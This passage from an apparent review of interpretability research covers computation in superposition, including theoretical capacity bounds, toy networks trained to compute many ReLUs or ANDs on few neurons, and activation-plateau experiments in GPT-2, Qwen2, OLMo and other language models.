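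A universal AND layer makes about m²/2 ANDs readable, but the next layer can't take them all as inputs, so a deep network has to select the ones it needs. Adler and Shavit use a counting argument to prove a lower bound on how many bits of parameters such a network needs. Their network has to compute a specified list of m′ functions, such as particular ANDs in a particular order. Each possible list needs its own setting of the parameters, and B bits allow at most 2^B settings, so B must be at least log₂ of the number of possible lists.

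The simplest case is a network that only has to rearrange its features in a specified order. There are 1,000! ways to order 1,000 features, and log₂(1,000!) is about 8,530, so the network's parameters must hold at least 8,530 bits. If those parameters were all one-bit weights in a single square matrix, the network would need at least 93 neurons. In general, a network that computes m′ functions needs on the order of m′ log m′ bits. If the number of layers and the number of bits per parameter are fixed, it needs on the order of √(m′ log m′) neurons. The bound has the same form for a network that gets a fixed share of inputs wrong, as long as that share is less than half.

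Equivalently, a layer of n neurons can compute at most on the order of n²/log n features. Ignoring the unknown constant factor, that is about 1.2 million for an MLP layer in GPT-2 small. A vector of length n can represent a number of features exponential in n, which is a reason to distrust estimates of a model's feature count based only on how many directions fit into its activations. The universal AND in Theorem 1 is consistent with this limit because it computes the AND of every pair, so its weights don't have to encode which pairs to compute, and because the readout vectors are not part of the network.

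Adler and Shavit also construct a network that comes close to their bound. It computes any m′ chosen ANDs without error, using about √m′·log m′ neurons and a fixed number of layers. Unlike the design of Hänni and colleagues, it assigns a random set of neurons to each AND rather than to each input, and sends both of the AND's inputs to that set. According to Adler and Shavit, later work found the same arrangement in small networks trained normally.

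This network also uses thresholds to remove noise before the next step, even when it only rearranges features. Two rather different designs both do this, which is some evidence that correction is hard to avoid, though both teams wanted layers they could stack without limit.

### Two predictions for language models

If a language model corrects errors in this way, it should absorb small perturbations. Adding a short random vector to an activation just before a correction layer shifts every feature's reading a little, and with it the total in every unit. As long as each total stays on the same flat step, the layer's output does not change. A longer vector pushes some totals over an edge, and the output changes suddenly. A graph of the later change against the size of the perturbation should therefore start flat and then rise, whereas a model that passed its activations along would respond in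 proportion from the start. Hänni and colleagues draw this conclusion themselves and regard the activation plateaus that Heimersheim and Mendel found in GPT-2 small as weak evidence for it.

A perturbation should also have to be larger to survive error correction in a generic direction than in a feature direction. A long enough vector along a feature direction effectively switches that feature on, and a correction layer can't remove it without also removing real features. A random vector of the same length looks like ordinary interference, which the layer can remove. The layer would still remove a short vector along a feature direction, such as one of length 0.2, by rounding it to zero.

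The gap between the effects of random and feature-direction perturbations depends on how many features the network has. A correction unit reads many features at once, and a random perturbation shifts all of them slightly. With far fewer than d^(3/2) features, these shifts together have much less effect than an equally long perturbation along a feature direction. As the number of features approaches d^(3/2), the network's capacity, the two effects become comparable. A small gap could therefore mean either that the model has no such correction or that it is close to capacity.

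The second prediction is still more informative, because many mechanisms could make a network insensitive to small changes, but fewer would make it insensitive only in some directions.

### Random networks make ANDs readable too

Testing the second prediction requires a way to find the features that a model uses, and the same theory shows that reading a property off the activations is not enough to establish that the model uses it. Theorem 3 of Hänni and colleagues states that if an untrained layer with random weights has enough neurons, a linear readout can recover the AND of every pair of its inputs to within ε.

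The readout for features A and B sorts the neurons into two groups. In one, the weights from A and B have the same sign, and in the other they have opposite signs. The readout subtracts the average output of the second group from that of the first. Suppose the weights follow a standard normal distribution and no other features are active:

| Active features | Average output, same signs | Average output, opposite signs | Difference |
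|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A or B alone | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| A and B | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.47 |

When both features are active, their weights reinforce each other in the first group and partly cancel in the second. Multiplying the difference between the groups by about 2.1 gives 1 if both features are present and 0 otherwise. Other active features add noise, which averages out over many neurons.

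Hänni and colleagues offer this as a reason to think that real networks could learn to compute in superposition, because the ANDs are already there before training begins. But it also means that a probe trained to detect "the text is in French and mentions a dog" could succeed on a model that has never used that combination for anything. The same holds for "A or B but not both", because it equals A + B − 2(A and B), which a linear probe can compute from A, B and their AND. This might explain an earlier finding that probes can recover such combinations of arbitrary concepts from language models. For the same reason, Hänni and colleagues doubt that models actively use all the features that SAEs identify.

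Perturbation experiments could in principle distinguish the two cases. If no later layer uses a combination, moving an activation along that combination's direction should have no more effect than moving it along a generic direction, after accounting for any overlap with features the model does use.

### How far the theory applies to language models

The proofs assume that each feature is either present or absent, and the rounding step depends on this assumption. If a feature could take any value between 0 and 1, a layer that rounds to whole numbers would erase a true value of 0.2 along with the interference. A layer could instead set readings below a small threshold to zero and leave larger ones unchanged, and Hänni and colleagues suggest such a function for SAEs. This would stop absent features from appearing present, but it would not correct errors in active features, which could still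 accumulate.

The guarantees also require very sparse inputs. The formula in Theorem 8, with logarithms and constants left out, gives about 186,000 neurons per layer for 10,000 features with 20 active at once, far more than one neuron per feature. The width of Adler and Shavit's network is even more sensitive to the number of active inputs, v. It grows with v·2^v, which is about 21 million when v is 20. These are upper bounds for particular designs, and a better design might need far fewer neurons. Hänni and colleagues say it remains open whether a significant fraction of the features in real networks are sparse at all.

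Even with few active features, results that ignore constants and logarithms can be uninformative at realistic sizes. Taken literally, the width log⁸m in Theorem 1 is about 5 million neurons for 1,000 features, ten times the number of feature pairs. The example with 10,000 neurons suggests that the construction needs far fewer in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

Li and colleagues derive, with exact constants, how many dimensions a vector needs for threshold units, one for each pair of features, to read every AND from it correctly. For 10 active features out of 10,000, their leading-order formulas give between about 1,150 and 1,840 dimensions, depending on where the cutoff lies and on whether every output has to be right with high probability or the average number of errors has to vanish. The second requirement is stricter because many units use the same reading, so one misread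 feature can cause errors in thousands of ANDs at once. GPT-2 small, with 768 dimensions, would have too few to meet either requirement, but no language model needs all 50 million ANDs of 10,000 features.

The networks in these proofs also have no residual stream. Every layer replaces the whole activation, so errors pass from each layer to the next. In a transformer, a feature written at layer 2 can reach layer 20 without any layer recomputing it. Interference from other features would still accumulate, but the model might not need separate correction layers, because each neuron could use its own bias to filter out interference when it reads the feature, as the "social security" neurons in Pythia appear to do.

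Theorem 8 shows that error correction is sufficient in one construction, not that every network that computes in superposition needs it. The case for necessity is an informal argument that linear readouts always leave some interference, computing with those readings tends to amplify it, and only a nonlinear step can remove it. This argument is convincing for long chains of computation but weak for short ones. Hänni and colleagues also describe how to reduce depth by computing several levels of a circuit in a single layer, using ANDs of more than two features. The resources this requires roughly double with each extra level, so it is practical only for a few levels. A language model that computed in superposition for only two or three steps at a time might tolerate the errors, and the absence of plateaus would then be only weak evidence that it doesn't compute in superposition.

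## Whether training produces computation in superposition

Hänni and colleagues chose every weight of their networks by hand. Their proofs show that a layer can compute more functions than it has neurons, but training might not produce such weights, or might produce a simpler solution. Since 2025, several researchers have trained small networks on tasks that seem to need more functions than the network has neurons. The network that started this work appeared to compute in superposition but turned out to be doing something else.

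### A hundred functions on fifty neurons

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, wanted a test case for a method that splits a network's weights into parts with one job each. Their network received 100 numbers, most of them zero and the rest between −1 and 1. A fixed random matrix gave each number its own direction in a residual stream of 1,000 dimensions. A single MLP layer with 50 ReLU neurons read from the stream and added its output back, and the network then read 100 outputs along the same 100 directions. Output i had to equal

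xᵢ + ReLU(xᵢ)

The stream already carries xᵢ, so the MLP layer apparently has to compute 100 ReLUs with 50 neurons.

The obvious way to do this without superposition is to give each neuron one feature and ignore the other 50. Ignoring a feature gives no error when its value x is negative, because the ReLU is then zero, and a squared error of x² when x is positive. The average error over the whole range of x is 1/6. Since the network ignores half the features, this naive solution has a loss of 1/12 (0.0833) per active feature. The trained network reached about 0.06. It also seemed to treat all features equally, and each of its neurons contributed to several outputs.

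Braun and colleagues called the phenomenon "compressed computation" rather than superposition because they suspected, but couldn't establish, that the solution depended less on sparse inputs than superposition should.

### The gain came from the labels

Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2025), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the improvement to the residual connection, the path that carries the input past the neurons. A hundred random directions in 1,000 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.03, so the values that the network reads from the stream contain interference. The required outputs contain none, so the neurons have to cancel it as well as compute the ReLUs. Their real task is

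y = ReLU(x) + Mx

where the mixing matrix M contains the overlaps with their signs reversed, and zeros on the diagonal. For example, if input 7 has value 1 and its direction overlaps that of output 12 by 0.03, the neurons should add −0.03 to output 12.

Mixing makes the task easier, even though it gives the network more to compute. Bhagat and colleagues dropped the residual stream and trained networks directly on this formula, with mixing matrices whose typical entry ranged from 0 to 0.08. As the entries grew, the loss at first fell almost linearly, and it rose again only when they were large. With sparse inputs and no mixing, no trained network beat the naive solution.

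Braun's team had assumed that the residual connection only helped training find a good solution. If so, a solution found with mixing should keep working on the clean task. Bhagat's team tested this by training a network with mixing, moving its weights to the clean task, and continuing training there. The loss immediately rose to the naive level or above.

A rough calculation shows how mixing can help. On the clean task, the required response is equally strong along every direction in the 100-dimensional input space. Fifty neurons can cover only 50 independent directions, so half the required output is missing whichever directions they cover. Mixing strengthens the required response along some directions and weakens it along others, so the neurons can cover the 50 directions where it is strongest and lose less by leaving out the rest. If the layer responds linearly to positive inputs and does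 not respond to negative ones, this predicts a loss of about 0.064 for the original network, close to the 0.06 it reached.

The trained weights fit this account, since the neurons read and wrote mostly within the 50-dimensional space where mixing adds to the required response. Bhagat and colleagues also derived weights from the mixing matrix without training. These beat the naive loss too, but by less than the trained weights, whose workings the team has not fully explained.

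The original network shared its neurons among features, treated all features alike and beat the obvious baseline, but had no clever way to compute 100 ReLUs. Therefore, none of these signs is enough by itself to show computation in superposition.

### Why the loss function matters

In *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026), Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim removed the residual connection, so the target was ReLU(x). Each of the 100 inputs was active with probability 0.02, so two were active on average. When trained on squared error, the 50 neurons learned half the features and ignored the rest, as Bhagat's results would suggest. They then trained the network on the fourth power of the error, as Lucius Bushnaq, one of Braun's co-authors, had proposed, and it learned all 100 features about equally well.

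The case of one active feature with value 1 shows why the power matters. The naive network outputs 1 for half the features, which is correct, and 0 for the others. A network that shares its neurons outputs some value c in the right place and leaks into the other 99 outputs. For 100 features on 50 neurons, the minimum overlap that geometry allows makes a typical leak about a tenth of c. The errors, added up over all 100 outputs, are then:

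| Solution | Squared error | Fourth power of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Naive, averaged over features | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Shared neurons, c = 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| Shared neurons, c = 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.006 |

Sharing can at best tie with the naive solution on squared error. No layer of this kind can get below 0.50 on such inputs, because all 100 outputs are weighted sums of the same 50 numbers. When several features are active, shared neurons also cause interference that the naive solution avoids. The fourth power penalizes one error of 1 as much as 10,000 errors of 0.1, whereas squaring penalizes it as much as 100, so under the fourth power many small errors from sharing are much better than an occasional complete failure.

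In this simplified calculation, the fourth-power error is lowest when c is about 0.82. The trained network's outputs were about 0.81 times the correct values. Its active outputs are too small because the scaling that shrinks them also shrinks the leaks into the inactive outputs.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim got similar results when they replaced the exponent of 4 with 2.5, 3, 6 or 8. They measured how evenly each network spread its error across features by dividing the standard deviation of the features' errors by their mean. This ratio is 1 if half the features have no error and the other half have equal errors. It was 0.999 for training on squared error and between 0.028 and 0.046 for every higher exponent.

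Since Braun's network also treated its features evenly, the size of the improvement is the more important evidence. On the fourth-power loss, the naive solution was about 28 times worse than the trained network. It was still about 26 times worse after the best constant was added to the outputs of the ignored features. With the mixing removed, sharing neurons is the only plausible source of such a large gain.

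### Codewords of five to seven neurons

The researchers also worked out most of how the fourth-power network functions. Its input weights fall into two distinct groups, one around 0.34 and one around −0.02. The large weights assign each feature a "codeword", a set of five to seven neurons that respond to it. Each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 codewords, and any two codewords share about 0.5 neurons on average.

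When a feature has a positive value, the neurons in its codeword fire in proportion to that value. The small negative weights push the other neurons below zero, so the ReLU sets them to zero. When the value is negative, the codeword neurons don't fire and the others fire only very weakly, so the output is close to the correct value, zero.

The output weights approximately reverse the input weights. They are almost proportional (cosine similarity 0.996) to the pseudoinverse of the input matrix, which is the best substitute for an inverse when a matrix has none. Replacing the trained output weights with a scaled pseudoinverse raised the loss by only 15 per cent, and most of that increase arose because the input weights had adapted to the original output weights. A network trained with the pseudoinverse from the start was only 5 per cent worse.

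If codewords identify features, it should matter which neurons fire but not their exact activations. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested this by taking the activations that one feature produced and placing them on another feature's codeword of the same length. The second feature then had the largest output for every pair they could test.

They also replaced the network's 10,000 weights with the list of codewords and three numbers: one value shared by all input weights inside a codeword, another shared by all those outside it, and a scale for the pseudoinverse. This simplified network had 1.13 times the loss of the trained one.

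Even the particular codewords did not matter much. The researchers generated random codewords of five neurons, using each neuron equally often, and then adjusted them to reduce overlaps. These codewords gave 1.12 times the trained loss. Without the adjustment, the loss was 1.67 times the trained loss, and without equal use of the neurons either, it was 1.90 times. The remaining gap comes from variation in the individual weights, which the researchers only partly understand. For example, neurons in more codewords have smaller weights.

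These results are good evidence that the network computes in superposition, and its codewords resemble the random sparse codes of Hänni and colleagues. But the computation is approximate. An active feature with value 1 produces an output of 0.81 and leaks roughly 0.08 into other outputs that should be zero. Whether this counts as computing 100 functions under Hänni and colleagues' definition depends on how large an error one accepts.

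The main experiment gives each input its own entry, but features in a residual stream may already be in superposition. When the researchers restored the random embedding in 1,000 dimensions, they found the same solution. They also embedded the 100 features in 50 dimensions, and 1,000 features in 500 dimensions with 500 neurons. The errors remained fairly even, with ratios of 0.20 and 0.06, but the researchers did not check whether these networks used codewords.

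Borobia and colleagues trained their own networks on this task, with between 50 and 400 neurons, and found the same split between the two losses. They calculated how many features can be active at once before some feature becomes impossible to detect reliably with a weighted sum and a cutoff. This calculation uses the totals entering the neurons, before the ReLU. With twice as many features as neurons, the results were:

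| Neurons | Trained on squared error | Untrained random weights | Trained on fourth power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| 200 | 1 | 6 | 8 |
| 400 | 1 | 8 | 10 |

Random weights do nearly as well as the fourth-power training here, so well-separated directions alone don't show that a network has learned anything. Training has a clearer benefit after the ReLU. With random weights, a readout fitted to the totals before the ReLU could handle more active features than the network's own readout after it, about 2.5 more with 50 neurons and 11 more with 400. Fitting a new readout after the ReLU recovered only about 1 of the 2.5 and 2.6 of the 11, so the network's poor readout explains only part of the gap. With weights from fourth-power training, the fitted readout before the ReLU and the network's own readout after it did about equally well. Training thus seems to produce codes that survive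 the nonlinear step, which matters for computing but not for storage.

### A different solution for pairs of inputs

Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained a network on the universal AND, the task for which Hänni and colleagues designed their first layer. The standard version had 1,000 neurons and 100 yes-or-no inputs, three of them active in each example. A weighted readout had to give the AND of each of the 4,950 pairs of inputs. Most pairs have no active inputs in a given example, so Newgas adjusted the loss to give equal influence to cases with zero, one and two active inputs.

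The network learned the task without the sparse connections of the theoretical design. Every neuron read every input with a weight close to one of two values, typically about 0.1 for three quarters of the inputs and −0.25 for the rest. For any two inputs A and B, this divides the neurons into four groups. With a bias of 0.05 and no other active inputs, they output:

| Active inputs | Both weights 0.1 | A: 0.1, B: −0.25 | A: −0.25, B: 0.1 | Both weights −0.25 |
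|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| A only | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| B only | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| A and B | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding the outer two columns, subtracting the middle two, and multiplying by 4 gives 1 when both inputs are active and 0 otherwise. A third active input adds noise, but the readout averages that noise over hundreds of neurons.

Newgas estimates that the variance of the error grows as s²/d for s active inputs and d neurons. For the sparse design it grows roughly as s/√d, which is worse when few inputs are active. Hänni and colleagues used sparse connections to keep the noise in each neuron low enough for a proof, while training only has to reduce the average loss. However, this comparison applies to large networks. At the size Newgas trained, the connection probability log²m/√d from Theorem 1 is about 0.67 with natural logarithms, so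 the sparse design would also be fairly dense.

Hänni and colleagues used almost the same readout for a random layer, so an untrained first layer would also have made these ANDs readable, though less accurately. The network computes more functions than it has neurons, but training the first layer may have contributed much less to this than the result suggests.

With ten or more active inputs, training often failed to find this solution, especially when the network had no more neurons than inputs. Some networks left the first layer's weights at their random starting values and relied on the readout. Others output about 0.4 for each active member of a pair, so they computed a sum instead of an AND.

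Newgas found that ANDs shared neurons even in a network with 4,950 neurons, enough to give every AND its own. Part of the reason is weight decay, which favours many small weights over a few large ones. So a neuron that serves many functions doesn't show that the network had too few neurons.

### A network that learned a Bloom filter

Gibson (2026), in *Neural Networks learn Bloom Filters*, trained a one-layer network to recognise which tokens are in a small set. The input is the sum of the vectors of the tokens in the set, each multiplied by a random positive number. The network must give every token in the set the same probability and all other tokens zero. There are many more possible tokens than the residual stream has dimensions.

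A Bloom filter is a compact way to store a set. Each possible item has a few fixed, randomly chosen positions in a row of bits, and adding an item switches its positions on. An item passes the membership check if all its positions are on. Every item in the set passes, but an absent item occasionally passes too, because other items have switched on all its positions.

The trained network seems to do much the same. Large input weights mark each token's positions, and the output weights use exactly the same positions to check for that token. When several tokens share a position, their values add up, so the active positions start with very different values. The neurons compress these values into a narrow range, so each position is effectively either on or off. As in a Bloom filter, a token outside the set occasionally matches by chance, and then receives about the same probability as the true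 members.

This network comes closer to error correction than the others. Its neurons remove differences caused by overlapping tokens before the result reaches the output weights. This works because the task only requires detecting whether a token is present. The fourth-power network could not flatten its values this way because it has to preserve the size of each input.

Gibson cannot yet explain why the probabilities are so nearly equal, and says there is no evidence that large language models use Bloom filters.

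### Recognising athletes by subtraction

Good performance can also come from a trick that makes superposition unnecessary. Another six-neuron network was trained on the same task as the handmade one, recognising eight athletes. A couple of its neurons raised the score for famous names, as in the handmade network. Others worked in pairs to lower the score for names that didn't match.

In this second method, each first name has a score and the matching last name has the opposite score. Suppose Babe is 1 and Ruth −1, while Peyton is 2 and Manning −2. One neuron computes the ReLU of the total and the other the ReLU of its negative:

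| Input | Total | First neuron | Second neuron | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Babe Ruth | 0 | 0 | 0 | famous |
| Peyton Manning | 0 | 0 | 0 | famous |
| Peyton Ruth | 1 | 1 | 0 | not famous |
| Babe Manning | −1 | 0 | 1 | not famous |

Two neurons can handle any number of athletes this way, as long as no two athletes share a first or last name. The researchers also trained networks with only two neurons, and these learned the method, although they needed some help to learn it reliably.

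A network that recognises 64 athletes with two neurons is a less extreme case of computation in superposition than it might seem, because the task has only one yes-or-no output and doesn't require a separate function for each athlete. The two neurons also give the same response to Babe Ruth and Peyton Manning, so no later layer could use them to look up which sport the person played. The shared neurons in the handmade network preserve the information needed for that lookup, and the researchers suggest that larger models may need something like them for this reason.

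### The loss and depth of language models

It is unclear which of these tasks most resembles training a language model. Language models minimise cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability they gave to the actual next token. Gibson's loss, the KL divergence, differs from cross-entropy only by an amount the network cannot change. Like the fourth-power loss, cross-entropy penalises complete failures heavily, rising from 0.7 when the correct token had a probability of 0.5 to 4.6 when it had 0.01. But it is averaged over a large body of text, so ignoring a rare feature might raise it very little.

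Depth is a larger difference. The theoretical case for error correction depends on errors growing from layer to layer, which cannot happen in a network with a single hidden layer. Braun and colleagues also trained a version with two layers of 25 neurons each, but it computed the same 100 simple functions, which did not require feeding the results of one step into another. It also kept the residual connection that caused the mixing. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim leave open whether anything like the correction layers of Hänni and colleagues would appear in a deeper network.

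## Activation plateaus in language models

Language models have the depth that these small networks lack. The first prediction of error correction is a flat response followed by a sudden rise, and researchers can test this in language models without knowing any of the models' features.

### What counts as a plateau

An activation plateau is a region around a real activation in which perturbations barely change later layers or the output. Its size depends on what counts as "barely". *Activation Plateaus in Residual Networks* (Nonaka, 2026), a thesis proposal, makes this explicit with a chosen radius r. It defines the plateau as the connected region of activations, including the original one, whose outputs stay within r of the model's original output. Increasing r therefore never shrinks the plateau.

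By this definition, every continuous network has plateaus, even an untrained one, because a small enough change in the input always changes the output by less than r. An experiment therefore has to show that a plateau is wider or has a sharper edge than one in some comparison case, not just that it exists.

The choice of measure can also affect whether a plateau appears. The KL divergence is at its minimum, zero, when the perturbation is zero, so for any smooth network its graph starts out level. If a model's scores for the next token shifted in proportion to the perturbation, the KL divergence would grow roughly with the square of the shift. Its value at 10 degrees of rotation would be about a sixteenth of its value at 40 degrees, which looks flat on a graph. The L2 distance avoids this problem because a proportional response gives a straight line from zero.

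### Real and random activations in GPT-2

Heimersheim and Mendel compared activations that GPT-2 small produced from text with random vectors drawn from a normal distribution that had the same mean and covariance. They applied the same random perturbations to both.

When real activations were rotated, the KL divergence barely changed until about 40 degrees, whereas it rose immediately for random activations. The late activations showed the same contrast in L2 distance and cosine similarity, so the flat start of the KL curve cannot explain it. The contrast appeared whether or not the perturbation kept the activation's length fixed.

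A 40-degree rotation is large: it moves the activation by about two-thirds of its own length and leaves each active feature at 77 per cent of its strength. But if feature directions are effectively random, the rotation doesn't increase the overall interference. The typical false reading depends only on the activation's length, which stays the same, so new interference replaces some of the old. A model that tolerates its ordinary interference should therefore tolerate rotation too, until its active features become too weak.

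The theory also suggests why random activations have no plateau. A random vector with the same covariance probably contains small amounts of many features rather than a few active ones, so some of their readings would already be close to a threshold, where a small perturbation changes the result.

In a brief check, Heimersheim and Mendel perturbed the twelfth and last layer instead of the second, and the difference between the real and random cases disappeared. The flatness must therefore come from the layers between the two, not from the final conversion of activations into probabilities.

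They presented these results as an interim report and asked readers to suggest trivial explanations for them. They said the plateau result on its own shows only that "GPT2 is weird if you go off distribution", which happens to agree with a prediction of the theory. They also found that some directions break a plateau sooner than others, but this result depends heavily on the choice of baseline direction.

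Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, measured the flatness. They moved each starting activation toward a random one and recorded the step at which the L2 distance at layer 11 passed 20. They did this 1,000 times for real activations, for random ones, and for two kinds of synthetic activation built from the latents of a sparse autoencoder. Real activations had more pronounced plateaus than the synthetic ones. So the model still responds somewhat differently to a real activation than to one built from a plausible number of plausible latents. The difference could come from the latents or from the way the researchers combined them.

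### Paths between two prompts

Random perturbations lead away from a real activation to nowhere in particular. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, instead moved from one real activation to another. They recorded the residual stream after the first layer, at the last token of two prompts, and then went from one activation to the other in a straight line. At each of 50 points they patched the mixture into the run on the first prompt and measured how far the final residual stream had moved:

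d(α) = ‖F(A) − F(A + α(B − A))‖

Here A and B are the two activations, α runs from 0 to 1, and F(X) is the residual stream after the last layer when X replaces the activation in the first prompt's run. Dividing d(α) by d(1) gives the relative output distance, which is 0 at A and 1 at B. If the output changed in proportion to α, plotting this distance against α would give a straight line.

One pair of prompts was "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in". The top predictions for the next token were "quiet" and "a", respectively. In Qwen2-0.5B, the curve for this pair stayed flat, jumped, and went flat again. The difference between the model's scores for these two tokens followed a similar curve, so the model's prediction also changed at the jump.

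Error correction would produce such a curve. Suppose one feature is active in A and another in B, so that along the path the first fades from 1 to 0 while the second grows from 0 to 1. Now apply the threshold function used earlier, with its cutoffs at 1/3 and 2/3. The relative output distance is then:

| α | No threshold layer | One threshold layer | Two threshold layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
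| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 |

More layers make the flat parts wider and the jump steeper. But a model can behave this way without storing or computing anything in superposition, since the example has only two features and they don't overlap.

Random perturbations around a single activation test the theory more directly than paths between two prompts do, because they resemble interference. They measure how much noise a model tolerates, but they do not show whether the region beyond the plateau is another meaningful state or gibberish. A path between two prompts can show that one stable region gives way to another, but it is a single line through a space of about a thousand dimensions or more, and it changes the features themselves. The flat start of such a path means that a partial change from one prompt to the other has little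 effect on the model's output, which does not establish that noise would also have little effect.

### Whether the regions follow meaning

Janiak and colleagues suggest that each stable region holds prompts with similar meanings. They also tested more similar pairs, such as "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", and got curves close to a straight line. They infer that both activations lie in the same region. But dividing by d(1) scales every curve to end at 1, however much the output changed, so a straight line would also appear if the two activations were far apart with no plateau between them. The absolute distance would distinguish the two cases. In the larger Qwen2 models, the contrast between similar and dissimilar pairs was smaller. The researchers suggest this may be because more capable models make more precise predictions even for very similar prompts.

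In a larger analysis of random pairs of prompts in Qwen2-0.5B, the pairs with the straightest curves consistently had the same last token, while those with the sharpest jumps had different ones. In one of the straight pairs, one passage ends "And when the" and the other ends "how much I am in the", and they have little in common except "the". After only one layer, an activation probably still represents mainly its own token, so these regions may correspond to tokens more than to the meanings of prompts.

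Some paths between tokens also pass through meaningful intermediate states. *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous* (2025) tested models on mixtures of two token vectors, such as those for "cats" and "dogs". The models treated the mixture as an animal, but whether they treated it as something that meows depended on the proportions of the mixture. Mixtures of logical operators such as AND and OR behaved like "fuzzy" operators with fractional truth values. A model that rounded every feature to 0 or 1 probably couldn't do this. Plateaus may therefore be common but not universal across features, which is roughly what the theory would require if some features represent degrees rather than only presence or absence.

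### Training and model size

To test more than a few chosen sentences, Janiak and colleagues sampled 1,000 pairs of unrelated 10-token passages from English books. They used five models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, three from the Qwen2 family and two from OLMo, an open family with published training snapshots. The endpoint B is slightly artificial in these pairs because it combines the second passage's last-token activation with the first passage's earlier tokens.

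They measured sharpness by the steepest slope of each curve. A straight line has slope 1, and a curve that kept a slope of 10 would complete the whole change in a tenth of the path. The median steepest slope increased with model size in both families. Untrained OLMo models gave nearly straight lines, and the jumps became steeper as the models trained on more text. The curves stopped getting steeper earlier in training for the 1-billion-parameter model than for the 7-billion-parameter one.

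The untrained models have the same layers, normalisation and nonlinear functions as the trained ones, so the jumps come from training rather than from the architecture alone. This comparison doesn't show what about the task makes the jumps useful.

Steeper median curves could mean that a model has more regions or that the borders between its regions are sharper. To investigate, the researchers took the plane through three real activations from OLMo-7B and coloured each point by how closely the model's output there resembled its outputs for the three activations. Before training, the colours blended smoothly. During training, patches of solid colour appeared and the borders between them narrowed. A few of the pictures hint that existing regions also split in two, so the model may be gaining regions as well as sharper borders.

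More training doesn't always strengthen such structure. Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, trained tiny transformers on an artificial language with 250 tokens. Any of 50 "M" tokens could precede any of 50 "N" tokens, and any of 50 "P" tokens could precede any of 50 "Q" tokens. They then moved in a straight line from the average M vector to the average P vector and recorded what the model predicted next.

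In the largest network, with four layers and 128 dimensions, a border had formed by iteration 300. The network predicted N from vectors nearer the M centre and Q from those nearer the P centre. This pattern had weakened by iteration 76,000 and disappeared by the end of the 500,000 iterations. By then, the network no longer predicted N even from the exact centre of the M tokens, although it still usually did so after real M tokens. It had memorised particular examples, and positions between them were no longer meaningful. The smallest network, trained for only 5,000 iterations, kept its border throughout.

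OLMo trains on trillions of tokens, few of which are repeated many times, so it has much less opportunity to memorise in this way. The two results are compatible if plateaus form as a model learns general patterns and disappear when it overfits. Nobody has yet tested this in a full-sized language model.

### Stable regions and polytopes

Researchers already had a way to divide a network's activation space into regions called polytopes. A network of ReLU neurons is exactly linear as long as no neuron switches on or off, so its input space consists of many of these flat-sided regions, and the network computes a different linear function in each. Several researchers had used the number of polytopes to measure how complicated a network's behaviour could be.

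Stable regions appear to be far larger. Janiak and colleagues counted how many gates in the last layer of Qwen2-0.5B changed sign between the two ends of each path. A gate in this model controls how much a neuron contributes, and it lets little through when negative. Of the 4,864 gates in that layer, hundreds or thousands typically changed sign, while the output usually jumped only once. The total number of sign changes along a path must be higher, because the count leaves out the other 23 layers and any gate that changed sign and then changed back.

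The researchers acknowledge that the comparison is indirect because they did not measure the size or number of the regions. The count also covers the whole path, so most of the gates could in principle have switched during the jump. Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Plateaus: Where and How They Emerge*, counted the switches at each step in GPT-2 Large and corrected for how far each layer's input had moved. They found a moderate rise in switching at the jump, and no such rise on paths without a jump. Switches are therefore disproportionately common at the jump, but neurons also keep switching on the flat parts, where the switches have little combined effect on the output.

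This makes the number of polytopes a poor guide to how many different things a language model can do. It also fits error correction, in which neurons must respond to interference to remove it. Many neurons could switch on or off within a plateau because they are cancelling the perturbation, but the count would be the same if those neurons barely affected the output.

### Tests on other models

The 2024 experiments were exploratory and mostly used small models, but later work has confirmed their main result. Shinkle and Heimersheim repeated the path experiment with a curved path, because a straight path between two activations passes closer to zero in the middle. For two perpendicular activations of equal length, the midpoint is 29 per cent shorter than either end. The plateaus still appeared, and they became flatter and their borders sharper with each additional layer between the patched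 activation and the measurement, as in the table of threshold layers. The earlier layers contributed more to this than the later ones. For some pairs of prompts, the measured response was again almost linear.

*Finding features in Transformers* (2026) extends rotation experiments to larger models and reports that Gemma 2-9B, Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-1.7B all suppress small perturbations. In Gemma, this held for both rotations and additive perturbations, and for L2 distance, cosine distance and KL divergence. When the researchers rotated Qwen's English activations toward Mandarin, the generated text began to change at about the same angle as the later activations did. This suggests that crossing the edge of a plateau affects the model's behaviour as well as its internal activations. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim then found plateaus in those three models and in Mistral-7B, Aya-Expanse-8B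 and Yi-1.5-9B.

*Transformer Dynamics* (2025) moved the residual stream to distant points and tested whether it returned to its usual course. It mostly did after changes at layers 7, 15 and 23, but often did not after changes at layer 0 or at layer 31, near the end of the model. These displacements may well have been too large to stay on any plateau, so the failure to return at layer 0 doesn't contradict the experiments with small perturbations.

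*Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) added a vector to the residual stream and followed it through later layers. The component along the added vector shrank exponentially, and the stream as a whole turned back toward its original direction. Each layer only adds to the stream, so the component can shrink only if later layers write in the opposite direction. Error correction should produce this pattern, but a layer could also read the added vector, write its consequences along other directions and then erase the original. The decay alone therefore doesn't show that the model has discarded the information.

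### The Gemma exception

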